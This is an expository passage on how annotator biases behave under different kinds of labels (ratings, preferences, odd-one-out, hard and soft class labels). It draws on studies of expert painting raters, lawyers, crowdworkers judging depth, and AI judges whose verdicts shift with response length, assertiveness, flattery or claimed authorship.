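The offset cancels only if the same person judges both items. Even then, the attribute bias remains unless both items have the attribute. If one annotator scores A, another scores B, and a developer turns the two scores into a preference, that preference still includes the difference between the annotators' offsets.

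The offset also cancels when an annotator sees three items and picks the odd one out, because this judgment depends only on the distances between the items. Suppose three answers have qualities of 6, 6 and 5, so the third is the odd one out. Adding 1 to each doesn't change which one the annotator picks. But if the second answer is long and the annotator's length bias adds 2 to it, the perceived values are 6, 8 and 5, and the annotator picks the second.

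Odd-one-out judgments lose the direction of the attribute bias. If three answers are equally good and only one is long, an annotator who likes long answers and one who dislikes them will both pick the long one. A model can learn from these labels that length matters to people, but not whether they like long answers.

With class labels, an offset has the same effect as moving the cutoff. An annotator who sees every comment as slightly more toxic than it is will mislabel the comments just below the cutoff and label the rest correctly.

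| Kind of label | Constant offset | What detects the offset | Attribute bias | What detects the attribute bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placed point | Survives | Average error vector against known positions | Survives | Error vectors with and without the attribute |
| Rating | Survives, but shrinks at the ends of the scale | Items with known scores | Survives | Ratings of counterfactual pairs |
| Class label | Survives near the cutoff | Error rates on items with known classes | Survives near the cutoff | Error rates with and without the attribute |
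| Preference judgment | Cancels if one person judges both items | Nothing to detect | Survives | Votes on counterfactual pairs |
| Odd one out | Cancels | Nothing to detect | Survives without its direction | Triplets that differ only in the attribute |

Every method in the table needs a reference from outside the annotator pool, because comparing annotators with one another shows only how their biases differ.

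Comparisons can also add an error that single ratings don't have, such as when an annotator tends to choose whichever item is on the left. Showing some pairs in both orders detects this preference. Randomising the order stops it from favouring any particular item, although the preference still adds noise to the votes.

The derivation assumes that an annotator has the same b under every kind of label, which may be false. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes people whose ratings and rankings of the same responses were inconsistent. They mostly explained a rating by saying why that response was good, but explained a ranking by pointing to differences, such as the losing response being "a bit unnatural". An attribute that annotators overlook in a single answer may therefore influence them when they compare two answers.

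Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, simulated comparison errors that affect only some items. They gave 1,000 imaginary texts scores from 1 to 1,000, and had the simulated annotator treat up to 200 of them as if they scored 200 points higher or lower. These errors affected the recovered ranking most when the scores followed a bell curve, because many texts then have similar scores and a 200-point shift moves a text past more of the others.

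### Rating and comparing the same paintings

The best evidence on how people's offsets differ comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which the same experts gave both ratings and comparisons. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting worked in three panels, each with its own category of 50 paintings. They scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same aspects.

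The experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and between 10% and 81% of each expert's ratings were a 1 or a 5. All of them had studied reference paintings for each score and could look at these again while rating. The panels rated different paintings, which could explain part of the variation, but each category contained a similar mix of good, medium and poor work.

An expert who uses mostly 1s and 5s stretches the scale instead of shifting it, so the wide range in extreme scores is not an offset. A comparison removes most of the effect of stretching too, because stretching doesn't change which of two paintings an expert considers better.

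Rankings from comparisons also matched the consensus better than rankings from ratings. On average, an expert's ranking put 78.7% of pairs in the same order as the panel's when the rankings came from comparisons, and 69.4% when they came from ratings. When Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into choices between the same pairs, all five experts agreed on 28.7% of these choices, compared with 42.4% of the actual comparisons.

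A coarse scale is a more likely cause of these gaps than cancelled offsets, because an expert who gives two paintings a 3 leaves them tied even if one is slightly better. Cancelled offsets can't explain the gaps, since ranking one expert's own ratings or converting them into choices already removes that expert's offset. Comparisons also supplied more data, with each painting appearing in about 24 pairs, but the researchers report that the advantage remained when they used equal numbers of judgments.

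This precision was expensive. Of roughly 115 hours of expert time, comparisons took 108 and ratings took 7.

The comparisons may also have had an offset. Every expert chose the painting labeled A more than half the time, at rates from 52.8% to 70.0%. They may have favored one side of the screen, or the paintings in that position may have been better.

Comparisons also can't show whether the paintings are good or bad overall. To convert the comparison scores back to a 1-to-5 scale, Zhao and colleagues fitted them to the experts' ratings of paintings on which the experts closely agreed. This brings back any offset that the whole panel shares. If all five experts rate those paintings half a point too high, the final scores will be too high as well, however closely the experts agree.

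### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 1 in log-odds. Annotators without a length bias pick the short answer 73% of the time, and two of them agree 61% of the time. The table shows what happens if they all have the same bias toward long answers.

| Shared length bias | Annotators who pick the better answer | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
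| 0 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 27% | 61% |
| 4 | 5% | 91% |

Agreement is the same in the first two rows, although most annotators are right in one and wrong in the other. In the last row, agreement is highest because nearly everyone makes the same mistake.

*JudgmentBench* used outputs of known quality, so it could measure accuracy as well as agreement. The researchers gave 51 practising lawyers AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, at three levels of quality. Each lawyer compared the three answers in pairs for some tasks, and for others scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written in advance.

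| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation between the lawyers' combined ranking and the intended one | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Cancelled offsets can't explain the lawyers' results either, because the same lawyer scored all three answers to a task. The rubrics may have been the problem, since answers of different quality got the same score on a criterion about three quarters of the time. If a rubric leaves out what makes one answer better, everyone who uses it will miss it too, so adding lawyers won't help.

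Comparisons took less time than ratings here but far more in the painting study, because 50 paintings form 1,225 pairs to judge, while three answers form only three.

The high correlation for comparisons comes largely from combining many votes. About 17 lawyers compared the answers to each task. If each picks the better answer 67% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Combining votes strengthens a shared bias in the same way. If 67% of lawyers pick the longer answer because it is longer, the majority will pick it about 93% of the time.

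The better answers in this study were almost always longer. In the follow-up with the lengths reversed, which covered 300 pairs, the best answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers split the original advantage into a part Q that stays the same and a part L that changes sign when the lengths are reversed:

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437.

This gives an L of 13.3 percentage points and a Q of 7.0, so length accounts for about two thirds of the advantage over guessing. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 94%. L may also include real quality as well as bias.

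### A shared error in judgments of depth

Ronchi, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) found a shared error that comparisons did not cancel. They wanted to train a network to infer a person's three-dimensional pose from a flat image. They showed crowdworkers 1,000 images of people with two body joints marked, and asked which joint was closer to the camera. Sensors had recorded the joints' true positions. The 301 workers made 25,000 judgments.

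The workers were right 67% of the time. The cameras in this dataset all pointed slightly downward, but the workers seemed to judge depth as if the camera were level. Accuracy rose to 71% when the researchers recalculated the correct answers for a level camera, so this habit accounted for about an eighth of the apparent mistakes.

The error from camera tilt depends on a joint's height, so it does not generally cancel when two joints are compared. An error that made every joint seem 10 cm too close would cancel. Suppose the camera points 10 degrees downward, and a person's head is one metre above the knee and 10 cm further away horizontally. Along the direction the camera points, the head is about 8 cm closer than the knee. A worker who imagines a level camera will say the knee is closer. Height therefore acts as an attribute in the formula, and the bias disappears only when both joints are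 at the same height.

Ronchi and colleagues write that a model trained on such judgments would learn this bias, but they didn't test that claim. They found that randomly flipping up to 25% of the training labels barely affected the network's accuracy. The bias changed the measured accuracy by only four percentage points, but its errors follow a pattern that a network can learn.

The researchers could detect the bias only because they had the true depths. They had no true depths for a second dataset, which contained sports photographs, so two of them judged 500 pairs themselves. Where the two agreed, the workers' combined answer matched theirs 90.2% of the time. This check would have missed the bias if the two researchers had also imagined a level camera.

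### How much a label tells the learner

Labels also differ in how much they reveal about the relationships between items. In *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022) compare hard labels, which name a single class, with soft labels, which give every class a probability or degree of fit. They assume that people have a hidden representation in which similar items are close together and each class has a centre. They then count how many triplet constraints, or statements of the form "x is closer to y than to z", a learner can derive from each kind of label. An annotator who directly judges whether x is closer to y or to z supplies exactly one such constraint.

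If an annotator labels a photograph "dog", it must be closer to the centre of the dog class than to any other centre. It must also be closer to the dog centre than any photograph with a different label is. For n photographs spread evenly over k classes, this gives

n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k)

constraints. A soft label ranks all the classes for one photograph, and a set of soft labels also ranks all the photographs for each class. Together they give

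kn(k + n − 2)/2.

With ten photographs and ten classes, hard labels give 180 of the 3,420 possible constraints and soft labels give 900. With 100 photographs and 100 classes, hard labels give only 0.5% of the possible constraints, while soft labels still give 25%.

Sucholutsky and colleagues treat labeling errors as random flips, each of which makes one constraint wrong. They don't consider shared bias, but their count of constraints suggests why a more informative label can carry more of it. If a bias reverses 5% of the constraints in the ten-photograph example, 9 constraints are wrong with hard labels and 45 with soft labels. Unlike random flips, these errors can all push the learner in the same direction.

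Suppose snow makes dogs look more like wolves to annotators. They might give a husky on grass a 10% probability of being a wolf and the same husky on snow 30%. The hard label is "dog" in both cases, so it hides the bias. The soft labels place the photograph with snow closer to the wolves, so a network that fits them has to respond to the snow.

Hard labels give this protection only if every annotator picks the most likely class. When annotators disagree, a network trained on their votes learns the proportion of votes for each class. Averaging hard labels from many people is a common way to make soft labels.

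Sucholutsky and colleagues also tested their theory on more than a million human judgments of small photographs. They worked out positions for the photographs from each kind of label and compared these with people's ratings of how similar the photographs looked. Softer labels matched the ratings better up to a point, then worse, perhaps because the softest labels contained more errors. The ratings also came from people, so a bias shared by the labels and the ratings would have improved the match.

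### Labels from AI models

Many developers now use language models to label some or all of their preference data. When one model labels a whole dataset, no other annotator's errors offset its own, so its individual bias has the same effect as a bias shared by all annotators.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how AI judges' biases depend on the kind of label. They had four open models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, judge pairs of chatbot responses. They then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering and had the models judge again. The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% when they scored each response separately from 1 to 7.

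In another test, both responses followed all the formatting instructions the judge was supposed to check, so the right verdict was a tie. When judges scored the responses separately, the scores tied 85 to 93% of the time, but when they compared the responses directly, they declared a tie only 2 to 7% of the time, even though they had that option. A small attribute bias can decide a comparison between two equally compliant responses even when it doesn't change a coarse score.

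Comparisons may be more sensitive to small differences of every kind, relevant or not. That would reconcile Tripathi and colleagues' result with *JudgmentBench*, where comparisons recovered quality better than rubric scores for the lawyers and for all eight AI graders tested. Tripathi and colleagues changed mostly irrelevant features, while *JudgmentBench* varied quality and length together.

AI judges differ in the direction of their length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured how five models responded to padding. A positive value means the judge preferred the longer response. The values were +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Combining judges would therefore cancel some of the bias, but the result would depend on which judges a developer chose.

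The direction of the bias can also depend on the test. GPT-4o was almost neutral on padded responses, but *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) compared it with people on long answers to questions, and in 248 of their 419 disagreements GPT-4o chose the longer answer and people chose the shorter one. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that process speech and found that, when people had rated two spoken answers as equal, all the models tended to favour the longer one.

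Some biases concern who supposedly wrote a text. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), AI judges scored identical texts higher when they carried a human name than when they were labelled as the work of a language model. The judges also tended to favour text from their own model family, with one Claude model as an exception.

Agreement with people is a limited test of AI labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labels from AI alone matched trusted human labels 75% of the time on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. Labels from people working without AI matched them 81% and 76% of the time. But if people share a bias, their labels will match each other partly because of it.

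One practical advantage of AI judges is that a developer can cheaply show them thousands of counterfactual pairs, in both orders, and measure their bias on each attribute before using their labels.

### Effects on the hidden layers

No published study appears to have trained the same network separately on several kinds of label from the same annotators and compared the resulting hidden layers. The comparison between label types therefore rests on the derivation and on separate studies, most of which measured only labels or outputs.

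The derivation suggests where in the network each error could end up. A network trained on ratings can learn a constant offset by changing one number in the readout, but training on preference judgments does not affect that number. An attribute bias can enter through the readout or the hidden layers with either kind of label.

When developers train a representation directly on odd-one-out judgments, as they often do with triplets, the loss depends on distances between activations, and there is no separate readout that could absorb the bias. If annotators keep picking the long answer as the odd one out, the network can fit their choices only by moving long answers away from short ones in the representation.

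Some studies come close to the missing comparison. Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added preference judgments to a dataset that already had ratings, and compared the accuracy of reward models trained on each kind of label. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) compared a model trained on ratings of image captions with one trained on comparative judgments.

*Pair2Score* (2026) trained a network to compare essays, then transferred the learned representation to a model that scores individual essays. It did not study annotator bias, but its design shows how a bias could pass from one kind of label to another. If the people comparing essays favoured long ones and this changed the representation, the scoring model could also favour long essays, even if the ratings used to train it were fair.

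*JudgmentBench* suggests training one reward model on its lawyers' comparisons and another on their rubric scores. Counterfactual pairs would then show whether length affects the two models' hidden layers differently.
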